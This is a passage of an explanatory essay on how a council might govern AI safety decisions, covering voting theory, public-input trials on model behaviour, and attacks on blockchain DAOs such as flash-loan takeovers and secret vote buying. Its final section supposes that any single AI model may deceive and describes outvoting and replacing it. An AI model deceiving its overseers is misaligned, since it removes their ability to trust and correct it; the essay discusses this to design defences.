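The last pair might dislike restricted access because it gives a few companies an advantage. Release beats restriction by five to two, restriction beats delay by five to two, and delay beats release by four to three. If the council compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

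Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. With at least three options, a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate at least one of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's ranking always decides the result.

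In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about honest voting. If at least three options can win and the rule always picks one winner without chance, then either one voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, a simple count of first choices gives release three votes and the other options two each. The two members who prefer restriction like delay better than release, so they can vote for delay instead, which then wins by four to three.

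Cryptography doesn't change either theorem, because both concern the rule that turns votes into a result. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a ballot contains a valid ranking but not that the ranking is sincere. Encryption can make it harder for voters to guess how others will vote, and therefore when voting insincerely would help them, but the members of a small council usually know one another's positions.

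A default can at least produce a decision in the example. If delay applies unless at least five members prefer another option to it, release fails with three votes and restriction passes with five. The council compares each option only with delay, so it never produces the complete group ranking that Arrow's theorem concerns. But it ends up restricting the model even though five of the seven members would rather release it than restrict it. If both release and restriction could get five votes against delay, the council would also need a rule for choosing between them, which it should set before anyone knows how the members will vote.

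## Who gets a vote, and what have trials with the public found?

A rule such as five-of-seven approval applies to a list of voters that someone has already chosen. The council's founders could have chosen different voters, or asked people outside the council to decide part of the question.

### The possible voters

| Voters | Strongest case for | Strongest case against |
|---|---|---|
| States | They can enforce a decision by law and are responsible for public safety | Some do not answer to their own citizens, and any of them may favour its own industry |
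| Developers | They know the system and have to carry out the decision | They profit from permission for themselves and refusal for a rival |
| Independent experts | They can tell whether a test or a repair is sound | Expertise gives them no special right to decide how much risk others should bear |
| Employees | They see problems that outsiders miss | Their pay, and often their shares, depend on the company |
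| Users | They know how a model behaves in daily use | They get the benefits, while some risks fall on people who never use it |
| People affected | They bear the harm and often notice it first | They are hard to identify before the harm happens |
| A random sample of the public | It resembles the population, and nobody can buy a place in it | Most members start with little knowledge, and the organisers choose what they hear |

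Allen and colleagues also include investors among the possible voters. Developers already depend on investors for money and computing power, so a vote would mostly add to investors' existing influence.

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues give an example of a decision made without consulting the people it affected. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added a feature in which GPT-4 describes pictures but not the people in them, and blind users protested. The affected group was easy to identify in that case, but a catastrophe could affect everyone alive, and a random sample is probably the only practical way to include them.

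### Which voters for which question

Allen and colleagues also consider training data. The public can't usefully review the enormous body of text a model first learns from, but it could comment on the smaller sets that developers later use to shape the model's behaviour. In safety testing, a sample of the public could say which harms to look for, and experts could then design the tests.

The choice of voters matters a great deal for technical questions, because a majority vote makes things worse when voters are wrong more often than right. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a containment system works, and each has a 45% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time.

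A question about values has no correct answer for the majority to find, so the voters need to resemble the people they speak for. A random sample of 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the whole population's result. The council could therefore ask experts and employees whether the repairs work, and ask a random sample of the public how much risk is acceptable.

### A constitution written by the public

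In the best-documented trial, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They could not match race, because the survey company did not track it, and they left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

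Some democratic theorists want to add up people's preferences, while others want people to discuss the arguments first. The trial used Polis, an online platform meant to do some of both. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, leaving 275.

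To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into groups that vote alike. The score of a statement *s* is the product of the shares that agree with it in each group *g*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏<sub>*g*</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*).

One of the two groups was nearly twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller would have won about 72% of all votes but scored only 0.285. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it.

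*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects a large group from being outvoted, but it can't protect a minority that the sorting fails to detect. The smaller group had 386 members, so if it had included 30 blind participants who all objected to a statement, agreement in that group could still have reached 92%.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed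 less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially on disability.

More surprisingly, the public's model reflected Americans' political opinions less well than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. The participants had asked for an impartial model, and a model that declines to give opinions won't answer a survey the way they would.

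The organisers had considerable influence over the outcome. For example, they removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot could not report anything. That question is important now that some AI agents can send messages. The process also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where safety decisions are usually hardest, and it did not measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such a model follows a particular principle, so even a developer who wanted to carry out the public's decision could not show that it had done so.

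### Quadratic voting and the Inclusive.AI trials

OpenAI started its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in the same year, giving ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how models behave. According to Allen and colleagues, such experiments struggled with frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in the selection of participants, and combining views on divisive issues. Inclusive.AI, one of the funded projects, borrowed its voting methods from DAOs, organisations that vote through programs on a blockchain, and compared ordinary weighted voting with quadratic voting.

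In quadratic voting, *v* votes on a question cost *v*² credits, so the first vote costs one credit, the second three and the third five. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people buy many votes only on questions they care about strongly. Suppose 60 people mildly favour a proposal and spend four credits each, while 40 people strongly oppose it and spend 25 each. The supporters have 60 × 2 = 120 votes and the opponents have 40 × 5 = 200, so the minority wins, though it would have lost 60 to 40 if each person had one vote.

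Sharma and colleagues recruited 183 people from groups that developers rarely consult. Half lived in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and some had visual impairments. They were not fully typical of those groups, since 73% had at least a bachelor's degree and 52% used an AI assistant almost every day.

Participants first talked to a chatbot about an AI-generated picture of a nurse helping a CEO and the stereotypes in it. They then discussed it with one another in a forum, where they disagreed more and gave more considered answers than they had with the chatbot. Many did not object to every stereotype but wanted the image generator to offer several pictures to choose from. Finally, they voted on four ways to handle such requests.

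The software randomly assigned each person to one of four voting systems. Each system used either quadratic voting or a weighted ranking, and either gave everyone equal tokens or gave 20% of the voters 80% of the tokens, as if they were early adopters. In a group of 45, the unequal split gives nine people 16 times as many tokens each as the other 36, so the nine control 80% of the result in a weighted vote. Under quadratic voting, 16 times the tokens gives a person four times the votes, so if each person backs only one option, the nine together have the same weight as the other 36.

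The average participant in the first round, which had 102 people, divided their tokens like this:

| Voting system | Keep the current model | Use more information about the user | Track and apply the user's preferences | Add tags to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 split | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Ranked, equal tokens | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
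| Ranked, 20/80 split | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |

Sharma and colleagues report that different voting systems produced different winners, but these averages put the same option first under all four systems, with only second place changing. The results can differ because the official count gave more weight to people with more tokens, while the averages count everyone equally. The voting method had a statistically significant effect on how people divided their tokens (P = 0.022), but the distribution of tokens did not (P = 0.63). When the analysis included an interaction between the two, neither effect was significant.

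Participants enjoyed the process, rating it 6.2 out of 7. They considered quadratic voting fairer than ranking, and rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic overall. However, they gave quadratic voting lower marks for participation and civil liberties. These ratings measure how democratic the process felt, not whether it produced good decisions.

A second trial applied the same four systems to a political subject. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) showed 114 Americans a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and GPT-4's account of it, then asked how the model should improve. "Provide more specific facts" received the largest average share under every system, from 33% to 43%. The unequal split made the result closer under quadratic voting, with 33% for facts and 31% for analysing the speakers' emotions.

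The researchers had also interviewed ten journalists, who cared more about emotion and narrative and complained that the model had missed the drama of the debate. The journalists did not vote, and ten people are too few to represent the profession. Still, the choice between experts and the public seems to have mattered more here than the voting system, which never changed the average participant's first preference.

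Sharma and colleagues claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised people much more influence than one person, one vote would have, but neither trial included such a system for comparison. Each group also voted on only one proposal, so participants could not save tokens for a question that mattered more to them, which is the main attraction of quadratic voting.

Voting with credits would not suit the council's decision to restart the run, because a developer could save its credits all year and spend them on its own model. How strongly a member feels is also poor evidence of whether a containment system works.

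### What the developers did with the results

None of these trials required a developer to adopt the results. Anthropic's own announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the project as a way to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic now treats the constitution as the "final authority" on how its Claude models should behave. A principle from the public would therefore have real influence once it was in the document, but Anthropic decides which principles to include.

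OpenAI consulted around 1,000 people in pilot studies, then about 1,000 more in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third of the second group lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

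Participants judged sample answers and were not asked to read the Model Spec, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of people approve of the rules. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may have been predicting what people like as well as applying the rules.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to pass. The company had a reasonable argument for making the final decisions itself, since people who judge one answer at a time may not consider whether a looser rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale. But it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched their views, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps may lack legitimacy.

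OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. Some participants in the debate trial doubted that developers would act on their votes and suggested government rules requiring developers to do so. None of the trials asked the public whether to release a model or restart a training run, so they offer little evidence of how people would vote on an AI safety decision.

### One person with a hundred names

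Open online votes are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Quadratic voting rewards this even if the attacker gets no extra credits. With 100 credits, one person can buy 10 votes. If she splits them over four identities, each has 25 credits and can buy five votes, which makes 20. A hundred identities with one credit each have 100 votes. In general, *m* identities that share *C* credits get

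*m* × √(*C*/*m*) = √(*mC*)

votes. Votes weighted by tokens don't have this weakness, because a hundred accounts with one token each count for no more than one account with a hundred. And if each identity receives its own 100 credits, as in a vote with equal shares, a hundred false names can buy 1,000 votes.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that bots and people with several accounts could have swayed a vote like theirs. They suggest biometrics, identity documents or reputation scores as remedies. Such methods are known as proof of personhood, because they aim to show that each account belongs to a different human being:

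| Method | What it assumes | Privacy cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The state issues one to each person | The checker learns the voter's name | Forgeries, invented citizens, people without papers |
| Iris scan | Every iris is distinguishable and the scanners are honest | The voter hands over a bodily trait that she can't change | People sell their verified accounts |
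| Vouching by acquaintances | Few real people will vouch for a false one | The system learns who knows whom | A few bribed members admit hundreds of false identities |
| Personhood credential | The issuer gives each person only one | The issuer sees proof of identity, but websites need not | People sell credentials or collect them from several issuers |

World ID is the best-known system based on iris scans. A device photographs a person's eyes, computes a code from the iris pattern and checks that nobody with a matching code has already enrolled. The person's phone can later produce a zero-knowledge proof that its owner is enrolled. The proof comes with a one-time tag that exposes a second vote, much as in the anonymous petition described earlier. The website checking the proof receives neither the person's name nor their iris code.

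Enrolment in World ID has caused more trouble than its cryptography. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024, both over the handling of personal data. In 2023, people were also reportedly selling their verified accounts. A scan can prove that a real person enrolled but not that the same person is voting now. Using World ID for an AI safety vote would add a conflict of interest because, as Allen and colleagues point out, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. A council that included OpenAI could hardly let the company behind World ID decide who counted as a voter.

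In 2024, a group of researchers proposed personhood credentials, which different organizations could issue using different kinds of evidence. A government or another trusted body would check that a person was real and had not already received a credential from it. The holder could then use a different pseudonym on each website, so the websites could not link the holder's accounts. If several issuers took part, a vote would have to accept credentials from only one of them or find a way to detect people who held more than one.

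Even a perfect system would only prevent false identities, so a developer could still pay a hundred real people to vote as it wished. This would work especially well under quadratic voting, where a hundred people who each spend one credit on a question get ten times as many votes as one person who spends a hundred credits.

### A random panel for the council

The council can avoid most of these problems by choosing the voters itself. Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 false names into a population register of 10 million. In an open vote with 5,000 genuine participants, the attacker could use those names to cast a sixth of the ballots. If the council instead draws 1,000 people at random from the register, about 90% of panels will contain none of the false names. Sharma and colleagues also suggest randomly selecting a changing panel of members to stop a clique from dominating. The council should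 draw from a public register rather than a commercial survey panel, because people generally sign themselves up for commercial panels.

The choice of threshold depends on how many times worse it is to permit an unsafe step than to block a safe one. This is a question of values that the panel could answer. The council should use the median answer, because nobody can move it much by exaggerating. A panel member who answers "a million" has the same effect on the median as one whose answer is just above it. With the error rates assumed earlier, and if half of all requests are unsafe, a median of 20 would support requiring five of seven approvals, and a median of 100 would support requiring six.

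Someone other than the developer should run the panel, since the trials show that the outcome depends heavily on who writes the prompts and removes statements. The members would also have to decide which countries to draw panelists from. Drawing only from the three member states would leave out most of the people who bear the risk, and requiring English, as OpenAI's panel did, would leave out many more.

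## What has gone wrong in organisations that vote with blockchain tokens?

In most DAOs, anyone can become a voter by buying governance tokens, the tradable units that carry voting power, whereas nobody can buy a place on a random panel. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the money DAOs control at more than $30 billion in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on these organisations. In many DAOs, a smart contract carries out the result of a vote without further human approval. Their failures are therefore evidence of what could happen if the council's votes directly unlocked a training run.

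### How a DAO votes

Procedures differ, but a typical vote runs like this:

1. **Proposal.** Someone with enough tokens submits a description for the voters and the code that will run if they agree. Members have often discussed the idea on a forum first, but this is usually a custom that the contract doesn't enforce.
2. **Record of balances.** After a short wait, the contract records how many tokens each address holds. This record, called a snapshot, fixes everyone's voting power for the proposal.
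3. **Voting.** Members vote for several days and can usually watch the running total. One token normally counts as one vote, so opening extra accounts gives nobody more votes.
4. **Result.** The proposal passes if more tokens vote for it than against it and enough tokens take part.
5. **Delay.** The approved code waits, often for a few days, so that members can inspect it or withdraw their money.
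6. **Execution.** The contract runs the code. In some DAOs this happens automatically, while in others a trusted person has to schedule it.

Some DAOs add an emergency council, a small group that jointly holds keys that can cancel a proposal. In early 2024, Uniswap, a token exchange that runs on smart contracts, recorded balances about two days after a proposal, and voting then took just under six days.

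### Who turns up

In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, members used only about 5% of all tokens in an average vote. Someone who bought slightly more than that could outvote everyone who normally votes. In three of the DAOs, one person already controlled most of the votes that members had assigned to representatives.

More recent figures are similar. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs on Ethereum. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. Most of the DAOs required holders to register before voting, and in those, an average of only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. One reason is that many people leave their tokens with an exchange, which usually doesn't vote for them. But an exchange can vote with its customers' tokens,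 and Binance holds enough of them to decide any vote in Lido, a DAO that doesn't require registration.

Low turnout gives large holders extra weight. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which only half of all tokens are used to vote. A group of large holders with 12.6% of all tokens opposes a proposal. The other voters hold 37.4% and favour it by about two to one, with 24.9% for and 12.5% against. The large holders raise the opposition to 25.1%, which defeats the proposal.

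Insiders have further advantages. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a study of 872 DAOs in which developers, administrators and other contributors had enough votes to decide alone in 7.5% of cases. It also cites evidence that people who manage proposals trade on what they know, earning 9.5% more than the market. The ballot may also influence voters. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that votes are linked to the choice of the proposal's author and to an option's position on the list.

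The seven-member council would not have the turnout problem, because its members are named institutions with one vote each, and the others can telephone a delegate who hasn't answered. But money can still concentrate control of the votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) summarises research which found that Uniswap representatives with ties to large venture capital firms attract a disproportionate share of other people's votes. On the council, one state might pay most of the safety institute's budget and be the main customer of one of the developers. If both followed its wishes, that state would control three votes, including its own, and could block any permission alone.

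Austgen and colleagues measure this by grouping voters who want the same results and calculating −log<sub>2</sub> *s*, where *s* is the largest group's share of the votes. A council of seven independent members scores log<sub>2</sub> 7, or 2.8. If three of them always want the same thing, the score falls to log<sub>2</sub>(7/3), or 1.2, although the council still has seven members. Nobody can observe what members really want, so the council would have to estimate the groups from past votes. It should also publish who funds each member.

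### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

The first well-known DAO, called The DAO, was an investment fund on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, before it had started operating, an attacker took about $50 million from it. The contract paid out money before it reduced the recipient's balance, so the attacker's program could request many more payments while the first was still in progress.

Nobody had broken the rules as written in the code. Ethereum's users could either let the theft stand, because the record was supposed to be unchangeable, or adopt new software that returned the money (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026, *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*). Most adopted the new software. A minority kept the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

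Kiayias and Lazos (2022) note in *SoK*, a review of how blockchains make decisions, that such splits divide engineers and computing power and make the smaller side easier to attack. Since its split from Ethereum, Ethereum Classic has suffered attacks by people who gained more than half its computing power.

A faulty contract could harm the council in the same way, for example by counting one member's signature twice. Testing the contract would reduce that risk, but it can't prevent the council from splitting after a disputed decision. Suppose the council refuses to let the run resume, and three members leave to form their own council. They can copy the whole record, so both councils would have the same history and could claim to be the rightful successor to the original. The developer would apply to the more lenient council, and permission from that council alone would be enough to restart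 the run.

Some DAOs make leaving easier so that a majority can't take the minority's money. In 2023 a group left Nouns, a DAO that sells digital art, and took its share of the treasury, about $27 million. This doesn't work for AI safety, because members who leave the council are still exposed to the risk. The founding agreement should instead specify which body's permission counts after a split, and the states should write that rule into their laws.

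### Steem and the company that changed hands

Steem, a blockchain for a social network, let token holders elect its twenty main operators. Steemit, the company that had launched the network, held roughly a fifth of the tokens but had promised not to vote with them. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company. The operators feared he would ignore the promise, so they changed the software to freeze Steemit's tokens.

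On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used their customers' tokens to help elect operators whom Sun supported. Each token could support up to thirty candidates at full weight, so the largest group of voters could fill every seat. The new operators replaced all twenty incumbents and lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests, but by then the two sides were deadlocked.

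Later that month many users moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out Steemit's tokens. In May the operators of the original network took tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, some of which belonged to Sun's opponents.

The council could be captured in the same way without anyone openly buying a vote. If one of its two developers bought the other, the buyer would have two seats. The sale might also end a promise by the previous owners to abstain on certain questions. When control of a member changes, the council should suspend that member's vote until the others decide whether it can stay. When filling several seats at once, the council should also avoid any method that lets one bloc win them all.

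### Beanstalk and the borrowed majority

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, had an emergency repair procedure that let holders of two thirds of the votes carry out a proposal as soon as it was 24 hours old. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the procedure was weak because newly acquired tokens could vote at once, even though the proposal itself had to wait a day.

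In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to a blockchain project that appeared to donate money to Ukraine. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes how the attacker hid the proposal's real function. A day later the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. The borrower must repay a flash loan within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender doesn't ask for collateral. In that transaction the attacker acquired about 80% of the voting power, approved the proposal, took the project's funds and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

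Kiayias and Lazos observe that the voting mechanism worked well but the voting weights did not reflect the community. The attack relied on borrowing votes for a few seconds, so it would not work against a council where each state holds its own seat. However, the council might also want an emergency procedure, and an attacker would look for weaknesses there first. The emergency procedure should therefore only be able to stop a run, and resuming one should always require the full procedure.

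### Proposals that nobody read properly

Build Finance lost its funds because its members missed a hostile proposal. On 9 February 2022 someone submitted a proposal that would give them control over creating the DAO's tokens. Members noticed, warned one another in a chat channel and voted it down. The next day the attacker moved their own tokens to another address and submitted a second proposal, which nobody noticed. It passed, and the attacker created new tokens and exchanged them for about $470,000.

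At another DAO, Synthetify, an attacker first tested whether members were paying attention. Over two months, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The next proposal contained code that emptied the treasury.

The council counts only signed approvals, so a request can't pass just because nobody responds. But tired delegates can still sign requests they haven't read. If a developer sends thirty small changes to its containment plan every month, staff may begin to approve them automatically and could let an important one through. The council should limit the number of open requests and have the safety institute summarise what each one changes.

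The Tornado Cash attack in May 2023 was more subtle, because members may have read the proposal before wrongly approving it. Tornado Cash is a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. The attacker copied a proposal that its members had accepted before and added a function that could delete the program. Members approved the program at a particular blockchain address, and the attacker then deleted it and put different code at the same address. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 genuine ones, which was enough to control the DAO.

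The council would make the same mistake if it approved "the containment plan on the developer's server", because the developer could change the file after the vote. Each signature should therefore cover the hash of the exact plan, and inspectors should check that the system in use matches that plan.

Even a careful voter relies on the voting website to record her vote correctly. For almost four months in 2021, Tally, a popular website for voting in DAOs, recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour. There is no evidence that this changed a significant result, but the error went unnoticed because voters could not easily read the transactions they were signing. The signed paper copies suggested earlier would expose such an error in the council's votes.

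### Compound and the legal majority

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large trader known as Humpy, asked the lending DAO Compound to put 499,000 of its tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund the group had designed. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* recounts that members of another DAO, Balancer, had already voted to close a pool that was paying Humpy large amounts of new tokens.

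The third version of the proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. The winning side had less than 7% of Compound's ten million tokens. Critics called the vote an attack, but the group had bought its tokens, announced its plan and won under the rules. Two days later Humpy agreed to cancel the plan in return for work on a scheme that would pay part of Compound's income to token holders.

The council would be open to almost the same failure. Five members could agree to permit one another's projects and refuse everyone else's, and every signature would be valid. Excluding a developer from votes on its own run helps only a little, because two developers can still vote for each other's runs. A state that hopes to host the data centre has a financial interest too. The council could require members to declare such interests, and let a court or an outside panel cancel a permission if a member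 with an undeclared interest cast a decisive vote.

Of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected, 14 involved control of tokens, nine exploited human behaviour or voting websites, nine exploited flaws in code, and four involved bribery. Some attacks combined several methods. But professional audits looked almost entirely at code. A council that paid only for a software audit would probably miss the problems that hurt Build Finance and Compound.

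### Buying votes through a smart contract

Buying a vote normally requires some trust, since the voter may take the money and vote differently, or the buyer may refuse to pay. A smart contract can hold the money and release it only after the agreed vote is cast. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), by Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels, demonstrated a simple version of this against CarbonVote, a system through which Ethereum users had expressed opinions.

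Some services now let people buy and sell votes openly. At Paladin Lending, holders deposit their tokens in a pool and earn fees from people who borrow the voting power. Borrowers don't have to post collateral because they never receive the tokens. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* compares newer platforms such as LobbyFi and Event Horizon. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) argue that in DAOs vote buying is legal, selling is profitable and coercion is easy.

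A Dark DAO does the same in secret. It uses trusted hardware, a sealed part of a chip that runs a program whose memory even the chip's owner can't read. The process works like this:

1. The program creates the seller's voting key inside the chip, so the seller never sees it.
2. The buyer deposits money and says which election to vote in and how.
3. The program casts that vote with the seller's key and releases the payment.
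4. The seller can keep using the key for other purposes, but only through the program, which blocks anything that would undo the sale.

Outsiders see an ordinary vote from an ordinary address. They can't tell whether the Dark DAO has bought any votes, or how many.

A secret ballot alone can't prevent this, because the program casts the vote and the buyer doesn't need to check it. MACI, which lets voters secretly replace their keys, also fails if the program has held the key from the beginning, because the program can block the replacement by not signing it. Fake credentials help only if the voter receives the real one somewhere the program can't reach. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the privacy tools that protect honest organisations can hide vote-buying cartels.

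Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a Dark DAO. They did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because voting power in today's DAOs is so concentrated that a briber needs to approach only a few people. The danger grows as more people share that power.

Bribing a large group can also be surprisingly cheap. Suppose 101 people vote by simple majority, and each would lose $1,000 if a proposal passed. A briber offers everyone $1 to vote yes, plus another $1,000 if their vote is decisive. Accepting leaves each voter $1 better off whether or not their vote is decisive, because the extra $1,000 covers the loss a decisive vote would cause. If the voters care only about money, they all vote yes and the proposal passes by 101 to nil. No single vote was decisive, so the briber pays only $101 to impose a total loss of $101,000. Austgen and colleagues note that the main difficulty is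 coordinating so many voters, which a Dark DAO would make much easier.

The council's seven votes are public, so a briber could check them without special hardware. The council therefore has to rely on laws against bribery, published reasons and financial disclosure for protection. A delegate may accept a smaller bribe than the institution she represents would, because she doesn't bear the loss. Feichtinger and colleagues make the same point about people who vote with other members' tokens.

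Dark DAOs are a greater danger to the separate secret ballot among employees and outside experts. A company with billions at stake could offer several hundred people a modest sum each, and nobody would see the payments. Voting in a supervised room without phones would prevent most of this, but an employer could then find out who had attended.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for borrowed votes is to record balances before anyone knows about the proposal. But people who have since sold their tokens can then still vote, while those who bought them can't. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* therefore proposes taking into account how long people have held their tokens. If the contract used the average balance over 30 days, for example, tokens held for one day would count for a thirtieth of their full weight. Averaging would not have stopped a patient buyer like Humpy.

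Delays give members time to notice an attack, but they also slow urgent repairs. For the council, a week between the vote and the restart would do little harm compared with a mistaken permission. The council could copy a rule from Lido, which has a second voting phase when members can only vote against a proposal or withdraw their support. A delegate who discovered an error in the test report could then withdraw her approval, but nobody could add a new one at the last minute.

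Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that an attacker can't sell them before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs with this rule had suffered an attack through bought tokens. But locking can also give control to intermediaries. To reward commitment, Curve gives the most votes and income to members who lock their tokens for four years. Many instead give their tokens to Convex, a service that locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. Convex now controls 53% of the votes at Curve, and similar services control 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

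Delegation lets busy members assign their votes to someone who follows the discussions. It can raise turnout, but it may also create a new elite. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes exceeded that of the ten largest direct voters by more than five percentage points. At Gitcoin the difference was 19.5 points. Austgen and colleagues prove that delegation can spread power if the alternative is a huge block of people who never vote, so its effect depends on what members would otherwise have done. The council doesn't need delegation for turnout, but if smaller states later shared a seat, they should be able to withdraw their support from its delegate at any time.

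Conviction voting gives a vote more weight the longer a member supports the same proposal. In a common version, a member's weight on day *t* is

*C*<sub>*t*</sub> = *x* + *a* · *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>,

where *x* is the number of tokens and *a* is a number below 1. With *a* = 0.9, a member with 100 tokens has a weight of 100 on the first day, 522 after a week and almost 1,000 in the end. Someone who borrows tokens for a day gets only a tenth of the weight that a permanent holder would reach. As Ballandies and colleagues explain, this lets a minority with a lasting interest gradually collect enough support. That may be fair when a community divides a budget among many projects, but it is dangerous for safety permissions. A developer could keep supporting its own request until it passed, although nothing about the run had become safer.

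Ballandies and colleagues also describe optimistic governance, in which a proposal passes unless enough members object. It saves time but lets doubtful proposals through with little scrutiny. The council could use it for decisions that only extend a pause, since a mistaken extension can be corrected later.

The last remedy is an emergency council. Beanstalk introduced one after the attack, and so did Indexed Finance, a DAO that two attackers tried to take over in November 2023. The first attacker narrowly failed. To stop the second, members prepared to lock the remaining funds permanently, and the attacker eventually withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO then gave control to a few former contributors who jointly hold the keys.

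An emergency council can react within hours, but it gives power back to the kind of small trusted group that the DAO was designed to replace. If the council can cancel any proposal, only decisions it accepts will take effect. Elections don't fully solve this. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO each elect seven people for six months, but the old members have to hand over the keys themselves and could refuse. In some other DAOs, such as Arbitrum, a smart contract transfers the power after an election.

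The AI safety council already consists of a few trusted members, so an emergency group would not contradict its purpose. The council could let any two members order a short pause while the others assemble. When a member replaces its delegate, changing the keys should not require the old delegate's cooperation.

### What Bittensor's voters decide

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its token, TAO, for AI work such as training models or answering prompts. It consists of many subnets, each with its own task. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. The network divides the payments according to these scores, and a validator's influence depends on how many tokens it and its supporters have locked up.

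In 2023 Bittensor introduced a system in which three people from the Opentensor Foundation, the network's developer, propose changes to its software and settings. A senate of up to twelve of the largest validators approves or rejects each proposal by majority vote. The largest validators also used to decide how much each subnet received, but since February 2025 the network has based those amounts on the market for the subnets' own tokens.

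This makes Bittensor a rare example of a DAO-like organisation that governs a working AI network, but its formal votes cover payments and software, not whether a model is safe to release or whether a training run may continue. It also has the weaknesses described above, since influence follows wealth and a small group controls what comes to a vote. If a subnet trained a dangerous model, the senate could approve a software change that stopped the payments, but the people who trained it would still have their copies.

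## Can AI models themselves be the voters?

Bittensor's senate votes on an AI network's payments and software. Other proposals would let AI models cast the votes themselves. Seven models could each read the test logs from the council's paused run and answer "safe" or "unsafe", which requires them to judge the logs correctly. Or each delegate could have a model that votes in her name, which requires it to vote as she would want.

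### Several models in place of one

deVadoss and Artzt assume that any single model may fail or deceive, however carefully its developer trained it. They would run several models side by side and treat an unsafe one as a Byzantine fault. The limits are the same as for the council's computers, so seven models can cope with two bad ones if the system acts only when five agree. Each model runs in isolation and can influence the others only through its vote. If the others keep outvoting it, a supervisor restarts or replaces it.

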